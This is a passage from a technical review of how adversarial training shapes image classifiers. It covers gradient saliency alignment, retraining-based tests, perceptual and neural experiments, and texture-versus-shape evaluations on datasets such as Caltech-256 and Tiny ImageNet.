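Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) replaced the visual impression with a number in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. With g as the gradient of the winning class's score, they define the alignment of a picture x as

α(x) = |x·g| / ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the Euclidean length of g. This equals the length of x times the absolute cosine of the angle between x and g, so it is largest when the gradient is a scaled copy of the picture. For a picture with just two pixel values, 3 and 4, a gradient in the direction (3, 4) gives the maximum of 5, and a gradient in the direction (4, −3) gives 0.

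The formula comes from a linear classifier that computes w·x and outputs its sign. Its gradient is w everywhere, and the distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖, which equals the alignment α(x). Moving the boundary further from the images therefore makes the gradient resemble them more, and vice versa. Adding a constant b to the score breaks this equality, because the distance becomes |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. A deep network with the usual piecewise linear units has a similar extra term from its biases, so its alignment follows its robustness only where that term is small.

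Etmann and colleagues tested this on networks made robust with a penalty on the input gradient rather than with adversarial training. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at several penalty strengths and trained 16 smaller networks on MNIST. On both datasets, networks with a larger median distance to the nearest adversarial example had a higher median alignment, although the rise levelled off on MNIST.

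Within a single network, the MNIST images with the most aligned gradients were also the furthest from the boundary, but ImageNet showed no visible relationship. The median of x·g on ImageNet was close to zero, which means that for about half of the images the gradient pointed against the picture, not along it. The absolute value in the formula hides this. In more robust networks, x·g spread further in both directions.

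Alignment is a reasonable summary of what people see in gradient maps, but a poor guide to what evidence the classifier uses. A gradient that copied the entire photograph, background included, would get the highest possible score. On MNIST, black pixels have the value zero and add nothing to the dot product x·g, even if the network uses the absence of a stroke there. The score also depends on how pixel values are scaled and centred.

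### Keeping the top-ranked pixels and retraining

Shah and colleagues tested directly whether large gradients mark informative pixels. Their measure, DiffROAR, builds on the retraining method of Hooker and colleagues:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every picture by the size of their gradient.
2. Make a copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each picture and sets the rest to zero. Make a second copy that keeps only the bottom k%.
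3. Train a new network of the same architecture on each copy.
4. Subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's.

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

The value is positive when the large gradients fall on the more informative pixels, negative when they fall on the less informative ones, and zero on average for a random ranking.

Shah and colleagues applied this test to fully connected networks trained on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They also tested a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-10, which groups 80,000 ImageNet pictures into ten broad classes. The gradients of standard networks ranked pixels well only on SVHN. On Fashion-MNIST, the rankings were no better than random for most values of k. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, DiffROAR was negative whenever k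 was below about 40%, so a new network learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest.

Robust networks had positive DiffROAR scores on all four datasets, and training with larger attack budgets gave higher scores. On SVHN, with 10% of the pixels kept, they scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the standard network. Robust networks also scored higher with other architectures. With 20% of the pixels kept, standard DenseNet-121, Inception-v3 and VGG-11 networks scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, while versions trained against an ℓ∞ budget of 6/255 scored about 15.

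This is much better evidence than the pictures, but it shows what a new network can learn from the surviving pixels, and the original network may have used something else in them. Shah and colleagues name the assumption that both networks learn the same features as the method's main limitation. The positions of the surviving pixels can also reveal the class, for example when the mask traces the outline of a horse. This could favour robust networks, whose gradients trace outlines. In addition, no ranking can do well if every pixel carries the same information. Retraining does affect the results. When Shah and colleagues tested the original networks on the masked pictures without retraining, the standard ResNets still did badly, but the standard fully connected networks no longer did.

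### BlockMNIST, where the evidence is known

To avoid these problems, Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image contains two 28 × 28 blocks. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square patch of lines that is the same for both classes. The blocks are stacked vertically in random order.

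Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, so accuracy can't explain differences between their maps. Setting the whole uninformative block to zero left nearly every prediction unchanged, which confirms that both kinds of network relied on the digit. Yet the standard networks' gradients were large in both blocks, while the robust networks' were large only on the digit.

Shah and colleagues attribute this to what they call feature leakage. In other images the digit sits where this image has its patch, and the standard network responds to small traces of a digit in either place. To test this, they trained standard networks on images that all had the digit on top, and the gradients were clean and concentrated on the digit. They also checked whether the noise was left over from the random starting weights, and found that gradients before and after training were uncorrelated.

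A smaller version of the dataset shows how adversarial training can remove the leak. Each example has ten numbers. One of the first five equals the label, +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. Adding up the first five numbers classifies every example correctly, but the gradient of this sum is 1 at all five positions, including the four that are zero. Shah and colleagues prove that a very wide standard network with one hidden layer can also end up with equal gradients at every position where a signal might appear.

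Suppose an ℓ∞ attacker can now change each number by 0.35. Shifting all five against the label lowers the sum from 1 to −0.75, and the classifier fails. A classifier can withstand this attack by ignoring any number smaller than 0.35 in size and shrinking the others towards zero by 0.35 before adding them up. The empty positions then contribute nothing even under attack, and the occupied one still contributes 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 in the right direction. This classifier has a gradient of zero at the empty positions. The network that Shah and colleagues trained against this attack similarly had large gradients only at the occupied position.

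The standard network's map in the example also correctly shows sensitivity, since a small amount of signal in an empty position would change the network's score. It should not be read as showing where the evidence is in this image. The robust map is a better guide to that location, but it doesn't show that a full +1 in an empty position would still change the robust classifier's score.

Other mapping methods didn't solve the problem. Standard BlockMNIST networks relied completely on the object, yet SmoothGrad, integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a blank image), guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and even occlusion all highlighted the uninformative block. None of them did so on robust networks. A noisy map is therefore weak evidence that a standard network ignores the object.

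### Why the gradients of robust networks have structure

If the structure came from some peculiarity of adversarial training, other ways of making a network robust might not produce it. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) tested this in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* They used randomised smoothing, which replaces a network f with its average over Gaussian noise:

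f̂(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

This is the averaged classifier behind SmoothGrad. It comes with a guarantee that the answer stays constant within some ℓ2 distance of the picture.

Kaur and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet pictures and smoothed it with noise of standard deviation 0.5. They then changed a photograph step by step along the gradient of another class's score, up to an ℓ2 distance of 40. The result looked like the target class, as it did for an adversarially trained network, whereas the same procedure on a standard network only made the photograph grainy. More smoothing tended to produce a single coherent object rather than scattered parts of one. The images still often lacked overall coherence (a solar dish came out as several overlapping dishes), and all the evidence came from visual inspection.

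Their hypothesis predicts structured gradients in any robust classifier, regardless of the training method. Etmann and colleagues' networks, whose only robustness training was a gradient penalty, fit that prediction. But the hypothesis doesn't explain why robustness should have this effect or establish whether more robustness is always better.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) claim in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that robust networks have structured gradients because they are much less sensitive to moves off the data manifold than to moves along it. The data manifold is the small part of the space of all possible pixel values that realistic pictures fill, roughly a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. A small move along it turns one plausible picture into another, for example by slightly reshaping an ear, while a small move off it adds something like random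 static.

For small changes the link is exact. If u is a small random change with variance σ² in each pixel value, the output changes by about g·u, and the average square of this is σ²‖g‖². If u contains only off-manifold directions, the average square is σ²‖g_off‖², where g_off is the part of the gradient that points off the surface. The ratio of the two is

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

which is also the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the surface. A network that barely reacts to off-manifold noise must therefore have a gradient that points almost entirely towards other plausible pictures.

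Robust training doesn't distinguish between on-manifold and off-manifold directions, so its tendency to reduce off-manifold sensitivity first needs explaining. Srinivas and colleagues start from a penalty on the squared gradient, which is close to adversarial training for small ℓ2 budgets. This penalty splits into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. Reducing the on-manifold part lowers accuracy, because the network has to respond to differences between real pictures. Real pictures never differ in off-manifold directions, so training can reduce that part without losing accuracy and should therefore remove off-manifold sensitivity first.

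Unlike the simpler account, this one predicts that gradients will first improve as training for robustness gets stronger. They should then get worse once the network starts to lose its sensitivity to meaningful differences as well, and accuracy should fall at the same point.

Srinivas and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, which they made robust with a gradient penalty, randomised smoothing or ℓ2 adversarial training. They estimated the directions along the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them. All three methods showed the same pattern. At the weakest settings, the networks reacted more to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. Stronger settings reduced the off-manifold reaction and left the on-manifold reaction roughly constant. At the strongest settings, both reactions fell and accuracy dropped steeply.

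To judge the gradients without relying on visual inspection, they compared them with scores computed from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The score is the direction of change that makes a picture more probable as a member of its class. The similarity between a network's gradient and this score rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then declined. The decline also appeared in overly robust networks on a 64 × 64 version of ImageNet. This favours the off-manifold account over the idea that more robustness always gives better gradients, although Kaur and colleagues didn't test such extreme settings.

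The account also fits BlockMNIST. No image in that dataset has a digit in both blocks, so when the standard network reacts to a trace of a second digit, it is reacting to a change that leads off the data manifold.

It takes a further argument to show that such gradients mark the evidence. Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which carries none. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie only in the signal. To test robust networks, they added a letter A as a distractor to MNIST digits and put noise on either the digit or the letter. The standard and robust networks both tolerated noise better on the letter than on the digit, but the difference was much larger for the robust network.

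The comparison with the diffusion model can't settle this point, because the diffusion model's score describes the whole picture, including any background that the class doesn't depend on. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the score is only a stand-in for the best classifier's gradient, and that they have no rigorous proof that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness. Their theory also doesn't imply that a robust network depends on the object. If cows usually stand on grass, grass is part of the signal, and an ideal classifier's gradient would highlight it.

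### Stable maps

Bansal and colleagues measured how much maps change when the image or the method's settings change. They used standard and robust versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The robust versions were much less accurate on ImageNet (50.9% for GoogLeNet and 56.3% for ResNet-50, compared with 68.9% and 75.6% for the standard versions), so the team tested all four networks on the same 1,735 images that all four classified correctly.

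When a little random noise was added to each picture, the gradient maps of robust networks stayed about 36 times more similar, by rank correlation, than those of standard networks. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the figure for standard networks must have been below about 0.03, which means the noise changed their maps almost entirely. SmoothGrad maps of robust networks were also nearly identical whether they averaged over 50 noisy copies or 800.

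An occlusion map shows how much the class score changes when a square patch covers each part of the picture in turn. Changing the size of the square altered these maps a great deal, and robust networks did not produce significantly more consistent maps. Results were mixed for LIME, which blanks out random groups of neighbouring pixels. Bansal and colleagues suggest that robust networks tolerate small changes to individual pixels but not the loss of whole patches.

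Part of the instability comes from the size of the patches. One test image showed only a tennis ball, 84 pixels across, on a black background. Patches of up to 29 × 29 pixels gave a blank map because covering a small part of the ball barely changed the score. An occlusion map therefore depends on how much of the evidence each patch removes.

Stable maps can still be inaccurate. Shah and colleagues observe that a method that returned the same map for every picture would be perfectly stable but uninformative. Bansal and colleagues scored accuracy, for example by how well the maps located the main object and how quickly deleting the highest-ranked pixels lowered the class score. When Bansal and colleagues changed the settings, these scores varied on average 2.4 times less for robust networks. A single map from a robust network is therefore easier to reproduce, though not necessarily correct.

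### Showing the changes to people

If a robust network's gradients point towards features of other classes, following them should change what people see. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this with online participants in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. Participants saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine animal categories. The pictures came from Restricted ImageNet and had been altered using the gradients of one of four ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. One had standard training, and the others had adversarial training at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

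The changes had an ℓ2 length of at most 30. A change of length 30, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a picture, would shift each value by about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. Gaziv and colleagues estimated that people tolerate random changes of this size.

At this limit, changes from the network trained at a budget of 3 led people to stop choosing the original category about 90% of the time, while changes from the standard network had very little effect. In a harder test, where the changes aimed at a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time with the networks trained at budgets of 3 and 10, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in a real picture of the target category, up to the same limit, did no better than leaving the picture alone. The method also worked on pictures from the internet and social media (55%) and on pure noise (70%). Viewing times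 between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

Robust gradient directions contain information about categories that people can use, so their structure is not just an effect of how researchers display them. The standard network's directions contain almost no such information. The match between people and robust networks is incomplete, because people needed changes about twice as large as a second robust network did to be equally disrupted. More robustness also didn't always make the changes more disruptive to people. At a given size, changes from the network trained at a budget of 10 disrupted people less than changes from the one trained at 3.

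The experiment provides less evidence about what the robust network uses in an unaltered photograph. The changes were up to ten times larger than those in training, and the method recomputed the gradient at every step, so most steps started from an already altered picture. A change that turns a dog into a frog may add a frog's outline, skin texture and colour together, and a person and a network could respond to different parts of it. For the standard network, the relabelling experiments showed that the quickest way to change its answer is through patterns people can't see. The failure of its changes is therefore compatible with the network also using visible features.

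### Brain models and neurons

Neuroscientists use image classifiers to build models of the visual system, which gives another way to test these directions. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted a regression that predicts brain activity from a trained network's internal features. They used existing fMRI scans of four people who had each seen the same 1,000 photographs three times, and concentrated on three regions, which respond most to faces, bodies and scenes.

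McNeal and Ratan Murty built such models from 14 networks and added robust versions of ResNet-50. All the models predicted the recorded activity about equally well. They then ran nearly two million attacks, searching for small changes to a picture that would shift a model's prediction the most. Models based on standard networks were fragile even at an ℓ2 budget of 1, while shuffled noise of the same size had little effect. At a budget of 5, where people in a pilot test couldn't detect the changes, a change that strongly affected one standard model did almost nothing to the others. Changes from the robust models carried over somewhat better, and the robust models' most sensitive directions overlapped more with each other.

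McNeal and Ratan Murty also enlarged the changes until each model's prediction had shifted by a fixed amount. The robust models needed much larger changes, which were easy to interpret. Changes aimed at the face region made a picture more or less face-like, and changes meant to raise the response of the scene region turned people into background. Changes from the standard models were still invisible or meaningless.

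They conclude that robust models capture the brain's own sensitive directions better, but the evidence is indirect. They never showed the altered pictures to anyone in a scanner, so every response to an altered picture is a model's prediction. They present these pictures as predictions for future experiments. The robust models may also overlap more simply because all of them were ResNet-50s, while the standard models came from a range of architectures. Larger changes can also be expected to carry over better. Shuffled noise of equal size carried over less, so size alone doesn't explain the result, but an equally large change with visible structure would be a fairer control.

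In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tested a related method by recording from neurons in three macaques. On the first day of each experiment, they recorded from typically ten sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects, while the animal looked at photographs. Overnight they fitted a network model to these sites and used it to design subtle changes to new photographs. Each change was meant to push the sites' activity in a chosen direction and leave everything else unchanged. The next day they recorded the responses to the original and altered photographs.

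The changes typically moved activity 2.7 standard units in the chosen direction, about 2.5 times as far as in unintended directions on individual pictures and almost five times as far when averaged over pictures. For three sites targeted one at a time, the average increases were 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 units, more than each site's normal range. The model generally overestimated the effect but was fairly good at ranking the directions by how easy they would be to achieve.

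McNeal and Ratan Murty count this study among those that use robust networks trained with neural data. The recordings therefore show that real neurons respond to image changes along the sensitive directions of at least one such model. But the experiments centred on a single model, which its designers had chosen for its accuracy and fitted to each animal's neurons. Measuring how much adversarial training contributes would require recording the same neurons' responses to equally large image changes derived from a standard model and a robust model that predict those neurons equally well.

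## Images with texture or shape removed

Gradient maps measure how sensitive a network is to changes in its input, which is different from what it relies on. Zhang and Zhu altered test pictures in four ways to test how much standard and robust networks rely on texture and shape. They concluded that adversarial training makes networks depend less on texture and more on shape.

### Eleven networks per dataset

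The experiments used CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of 64 × 64 images, enlarged to 224 × 224) and Caltech-256 (30,607 larger photographs in 257 categories). Eleven ResNet-18 networks were trained on each dataset. Nine were trained adversarially: four against PGD with ℓ∞ budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, three against PGD with ℓ2 budgets, and two against FGSM, an attack that takes a single large step. The other two had standard training, one of them as the deliberately undertrained control.

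On Caltech-256 the undertrained network scored 69.0% on clean images, close to the 66.4% of the robust network with the largest ℓ∞ budget.

For each network, Zhang and Zhu took the test images it classified correctly, altered them, and counted how many it still classified correctly. A network that "keeps" 20% still classifies 20% of those images correctly. None of the networks had been trained on images altered this way.

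### Stylising, saturation and shuffling

Stylising repaints a photograph in the style of another picture, here a randomly chosen painting. It replaces the photograph's colours as well as its textures with those of the painting, while large shapes stay roughly in place.

Saturation pushes every pixel value v, on a scale from 0 to 1, towards black or white:

v′ = sign(2v − 1) · |2v − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2

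At level p = 2 the picture doesn't change. As p grows, values above one half approach 1 and values below it approach 0. As p shrinks towards 0, everything turns grey. At p = 8, values of 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.94 and 0.97, so shading within a bright area nearly disappears. Values of 0.45 and 0.55 become 0.22 and 0.78, so the contrast between tones on either side of middle grey becomes much stronger. In most photographs this removes much of the texture and leaves the main contours, but it can exaggerate a mid-grey texture or erase the border between two bright regions.

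Patch shuffling, by contrast, cuts the image into a 2 × 2, 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 grid and rearranges the tiles at random. This breaks up the object's shape but keeps the texture inside each tile. On a 224 × 224 image, the tiles are 112, 56 or 28 pixels wide.

The results for Caltech-256, with the test attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, were:

| Network | Clean | Under attack | Stylised, kept | Saturation 1024, kept | 2 × 2 shuffle, kept | 4 × 4 shuffle, kept |
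|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 0% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 84.8% | 51.5% |
| Undertrained | 69.0% | 0% | 9.8% | 23.1% | 75.6% | 33.4% |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 79.1% | 1.7% | 22.1% | 34.8% | 78.1% | 35.0% |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 76.5% | 7.5% | 21.9% | 37.8% | 74.3% | 30.8% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 72.2% | 20.1% | 21.1% | 45.5% | 68.5% | 26.5% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.4% | 31.2% | 19.8% | 51.9% | 58.1% | 20.1% |

For Tiny ImageNet they were:

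| Network | Clean | Under attack | Stylised, kept | Saturation 1024, kept | 2 × 2 shuffle, kept | 4 × 4 shuffle, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.0% | 0.01% | 7.3% | 1.9% | 66.7% | 24.9% |
| Undertrained | 60.1% | 0.01% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 59.2% | 23.6% |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 69.4% | 0.2% | 18.3% | 10.8% | 60.2% | 23.2% |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 67.1% | 1.7% | 19.3% | 14.5% | 56.0% | 20.0% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 61.9% | 6.9% | 20.5% | 22.7% | 49.5% | 18.2% |
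| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.4% | 14.3% | 18.8% | 34.0% | 41.1% | 16.1% |

Every robust network kept more accuracy on stylised pictures than the standard network. Low clean accuracy doesn't explain this, because the undertrained network did worse than the standard one on Caltech-256 and about the same on Tiny ImageNet.

The smallest budget brought most of this gain. On Caltech-256, the network trained at 1/255 did best of the four ℓ∞ networks. On Tiny ImageNet, the 1/255 network gained 11 points over the standard network, while the best ℓ∞ network gained 13. Under the test attack, the 1/255 networks had only 1.7% accuracy on Caltech-256 and 0.2% on Tiny ImageNet, but that attack was eight times as large as the one they trained against, so they may well resist weaker ones. The contrast between robustness and accuracy on stylised pictures is clearer in a Tiny ImageNet network trained against single-step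 attacks of 8 brightness steps. It had 0.01% accuracy under the test attack, the same as the standard network, but 15.1% on stylised pictures.

So a network can get better at recognising stylised pictures without becoming robust at 8/255. The gain can't come simply from the attacker erasing texture during training, because changes of one brightness step can't remove texture that a person would notice.

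The pattern differed for increased saturation, where gains grew steadily with the budget. On CIFAR-10, at level 1024, the standard network kept 31.1% and the undertrained one 26.1%, while the robust networks kept from 41.8% at a budget of 1/255 up to 64.6% at 8/255. Robust networks had no such advantage when Zhang and Zhu lowered the saturation. At level 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the standard network kept 56.0% and the 8/255 network 47.0%. Lowering the saturation weakens contrast but removes neither shape nor texture, so this result may arise because robust networks tend to ignore faint patterns.

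Shuffling hurt the robust networks more, as expected if they depend on shape. But undertraining accounts for much of the effect at the smallest budget. After a 4 × 4 shuffle of Caltech-256 images, the 1/255 network kept 35.0% and the undertrained network 33.4%, while on Tiny ImageNet the undertrained network kept slightly more, by less than a point. The 1/255 network was much more accurate on clean images than the undertrained one, so a better-matched control might have shown a small difference. The effect is clear at 8/255. That network and the undertrained one had similar clean accuracy on Caltech-256, but the 8/255 network kept 13 points less after a 4 × 4 shuffle and 17 points less after a 2 × 2 shuffle. After an 8 × 8 shuffle, nearly every network kept less than 10%, which is too little to compare them.

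The gain on stylised images nearly reaches its full size at a budget of 1/255, while the gain on saturated images and the loss on shuffled images keep growing up to 8/255. If all three alterations measured a single shift from texture to shape, their effects should grow together. Stylising may therefore partly measure something else, such as tolerance of the fine irregularities that repainting leaves behind. The small differences between neighbouring budgets could also be chance, because there was only one network per setting.

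The choice of norm made little difference. On Caltech-256, the three networks trained with ℓ2 budgets of 4, 8 and 12 kept accuracies of 20.1% to 22.5% on stylised pictures and 21.0% to 28.2% after a 4 × 4 shuffle. The ℓ∞ networks trained with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 had similar accuracies.

### Filtering out fine or coarse detail

Zhang and Zhu also filtered the Caltech-256 test pictures using a Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness across the frame to rapid ones between neighbouring pixels. In one version they deleted the rapid waves, which leaves a blurred picture. In another they deleted the slow waves, which leaves fine detail and thin edges. In a third they deleted waves at random.

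| Network | Slow waves only, kept | Rapid waves only, kept | Random deletion, kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.8% | 16.5% | 73.5% |
| Undertrained | 14.5% | 17.6% | 62.2% |
| Robust (ℓ∞) | 71.1% | 3.6% | 73.4% |

This is the largest difference in the study. The undertrained network behaved like the standard one on both frequency tests, so the difference isn't due to low accuracy. The robust network did no better than the standard one on the random version, which suggests that it doesn't simply cope better with incomplete pictures. Zhang and Zhu don't give the robust network's training budget. They also don't give the cut-off between slow and rapid waves, so it is unclear how blurred the pictures were.

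Equating low spatial frequencies with shape and high ones with texture is only roughly right. Broad stripes are a texture made largely of low frequencies, and a sharp outline needs high ones. Images with only high frequencies still show many outlines as thin lines, yet the robust network scored just 3.6% on them. A network that recognised objects purely by their contours should have done better. The result is at least as consistent with reliance on broad areas of light and dark, or on strong contrast, as with reliance on outlines.

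### Starting weights, selected pictures and bent pictures

All the Caltech-256 and Tiny ImageNet networks started from weights from standard training on ImageNet. The experiments on those datasets therefore compare two ways of continuing to train a standard network. Adversarial training from scratch might change the use of cues to a greater or lesser extent. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, so the networks had already been trained on its classes.

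The starting weights also complicate the comparison with the undertrained control. Zhang and Zhu don't explain how they undertrained it. If they stopped training early, it would have stayed closer to its ImageNet weights than the robust networks did, which could explain some of the difference. They don't mention starting the CIFAR-10 networks from ImageNet weights, but they considered CIFAR-10 images too small to stylise or shuffle. Saturation on CIFAR-10 is therefore the only accuracy test that avoids the problem, and the robust networks did much better on it.

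Scoring a network only on the images it first classified correctly leaves out differences in clean accuracy. Multiplying that score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that the network classified correctly both before and after the change. On stylised Caltech-256, this share is 14.0% for the standard network, 17.5% for the 1/255 network and 13.1% for the 8/255 network, so the most robust ℓ∞ network has no advantage over the standard one by this measure. On stylised Tiny ImageNet, the 1/255 and 8/255 networks still outperform the standard one, with 12.7% and 10.2% against 5.2%. The 8/255 network also does better on saturated Caltech-256, with 34.5% against 16.7% for the standard network.

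The gradient maps in the study are consistent with its conclusion but add little independent support. Zhang and Zhu made SmoothGrad maps from 100 noisy copies of each image. The maps of robust networks were sparse and followed the object's contours, even when the image was stylised or almost black and white. The maps of the standard and undertrained networks were noisy throughout. But a network that relies entirely on the object can also produce a noisy map, as with BlockMNIST.

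Zhang and Zhu also looked at a network trained against spatial distortions, in which the attacker moves parts of the picture slightly instead of changing pixel values. Its gradient map looked like that of a standard network, and such networks are about as weak against PGD as standard ones. This narrows their claim, because it shows that whether adversarial training produces contour-like maps depends on the kind of attack. Training against bent outlines may even make a network depend less on their exact form. Zhang and Zhu report no stylising or shuffling scores for these networks, so whether they rely on different cues is unknown.

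### Measuring what each alteration removes

No alteration removes only one cue. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeated the saturation and shuffling tests with wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a ten-class set of 96 × 96 images. They point out that smaller tiles also damage texture and that strong saturation may remove shape. They measured accuracy and estimated the mutual information between a layer's output and the label, which is how much the output reveals about the class.

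In the last layer of the robust networks, this quantity fell as the tiles got smaller but changed only slightly with saturation. The pattern in standard networks was more complicated. Zhang and colleagues interpreted these results as evidence that robust networks rely more on shape and standard networks more on texture. But they had no undertrained control, and their estimates depend on the distances between a layer's outputs, so a lower value may partly reflect outputs that lie closer together. The study extends the earlier result to another architecture but leaves its main uncertainties unresolved.

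Stylising has a similar flaw. Kim and colleagues examined stylised pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. How well networks recognised each class from the shape in these pictures mainly matched how well they recognised it from edge drawings, rather than from silhouettes. The textures also carried some shape information. If the same holds for Zhang and Zhu's repainted photographs, a higher score on them indicates better use of surviving edges, not necessarily of the whole outline.

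Burgert and colleagues measured the side effects of several alterations on 800 ImageNet pictures. They used a texture score and a shape score, which both compare the altered picture with the original, which scores 1. The texture score averages local variation in brightness and the share of energy at high spatial frequencies. The shape score averages edge similarity and the correlation of brightness gradients.

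A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges sharp, lowered texture to 0.52 and shape to 0.80. A Gaussian blur lowered texture to 0.35 and shape to 0.66. A box blur, which replaces each pixel with the average of a square around it, lowered texture to 0.19 but also lowered shape to 0.36, so it would be a poor test of texture alone. Cutting the picture into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces left texture at 1.00 and lowered shape to 0.18.

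These checks improve on judging by eye, but they have gaps. The texture measures cannot exceed 1, so they cannot show any fine detail that shuffling adds along the seams. The shape measures compare pixels at the same position, and Jiang and colleagues show that shifting a picture sideways by just five pixels lowers these measures substantially without changing what the picture depicts. Burgert and colleagues also didn't measure stylising or saturation, the two alterations that much of the case for robust networks rests on.

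They tested whether shuffling hurts networks only by adding seams. They cut the two-pixel-wide seams out of a shuffled picture and laid them over the unshuffled original. With an 8 × 8 grid, a ResNet-50 kept 54.0% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 6.9% after real shuffling. Most of the damage therefore came from breaking up the picture, but the seams also did substantial harm. Zhang and Zhu had no such control, so some of the extra loss in their robust networks could come from greater sensitivity to seams.

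### Large-scale shape, local shape and the training recipe

Shuffling can break different kinds of shape depending on the size of the tiles. Burgert and colleagues use a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt global shape, the overall outline and arrangement of an object, and a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape, the form of its parts. They tested 20 people and twelve networks on 800 pictures from 16 everyday categories. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. Some of the results, as a share of accuracy on the original pictures, were:

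| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks trained on ImageNet rely mainly on local shape, not texture. Recognition depended more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The exceptions included zebras, corn and stone walls, which a network can recognise from a small tile.

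The two ResNet-50s differ only in their training recipe and have similar accuracy on the original pictures (95.4% and 93.1%). The basic recipe used 100 epochs with random crops and flips. The modern one used 600 epochs and added several stronger augmentations, including CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training picture into another, so the network trained on cut-up pictures. In the seam test with a 4 × 4 grid, the modern network kept 87.0% with the seams alone and 83.7% after shuffling, so little of its loss came from the rearrangement.

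When local shape is disrupted, the gap between the two recipes is 34 points. Zhang and Zhu found a similar gap, 31 points, between the standard network and the most robust ℓ∞ network in their 4 × 4 test on Caltech-256. Differences in recipe are less likely to explain their result, because they describe using the same architecture, augmentation and starting weights for all the networks on a given dataset.

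A 2 × 2 shuffle disrupts an object's global shape but leaves most of its parts whole. On Caltech-256, the 8/255 network lost 42% of its accuracy under this shuffle, compared with 24% for the undertrained network and 15% for the standard one. This suggests that strong adversarial training makes a network depend more on how large parts fit together, although cuts through the middle of a picture often pass through the object as well.

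### Equal damage and newer networks

Whether standard networks rely more on shape or on texture is still in dispute. Jiang and colleagues tried to compare alterations that do equal damage. They described each picture with a fixed set of handcrafted measurements and found the combinations that best separate the 16 categories in clean pictures. They then computed J, the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within categories. Their index of damage is

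1 − J(altered) / J(clean)

which is 0 when the categories are as easy to separate as before. At equal damage, all five of their convolutional networks lost more accuracy to blurring than to a distortion that bends the picture. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

Matching the damage may not be the only reason for the reversal. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with a smooth distortion that leaves no seams. At one pair of settings where the damage was not matched, four of the five networks already lost more performance to blurring than to this distortion. The index measures how well handcrafted features separate the categories, but a trained network may use information that those features miss.

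Neither study shows how adversarial training changes these results. Burgert and colleagues tested no adversarially trained networks in their main experiments or supplement, and none of the ten networks that Jiang and colleagues compared was adversarially trained.

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, compare their networks with adversarially trained ones. They trained a ResNet-34 on ImageNet photographs while pushing its outputs towards those of a network trained on event-camera recordings. An event camera registers only changes in brightness, so it captures edges more reliably than surfaces. This network scored 69.7% on clean ImageNet, compared with 73.9% for an ordinary ResNet-34, but it did better in greyscale (64.6% compared with 62.4%). When images were cut into tiles and shuffled, its accuracy fell more steeply than the ordinary network's as the tiles got smaller.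 It was also more accurate under ℓ∞ attacks of up to 1/255.

This network had no adversarial training, yet it depends more on shape and has some resistance to very small attacks. Kihara and colleagues conclude that the edge-based shape it uses differs from what adversarial training produces. A larger loss on shuffled pictures can therefore show that two networks both depend on spatial arrangement, but not that they use the same kind of shape.

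## Images with the shape of one class and the texture of another

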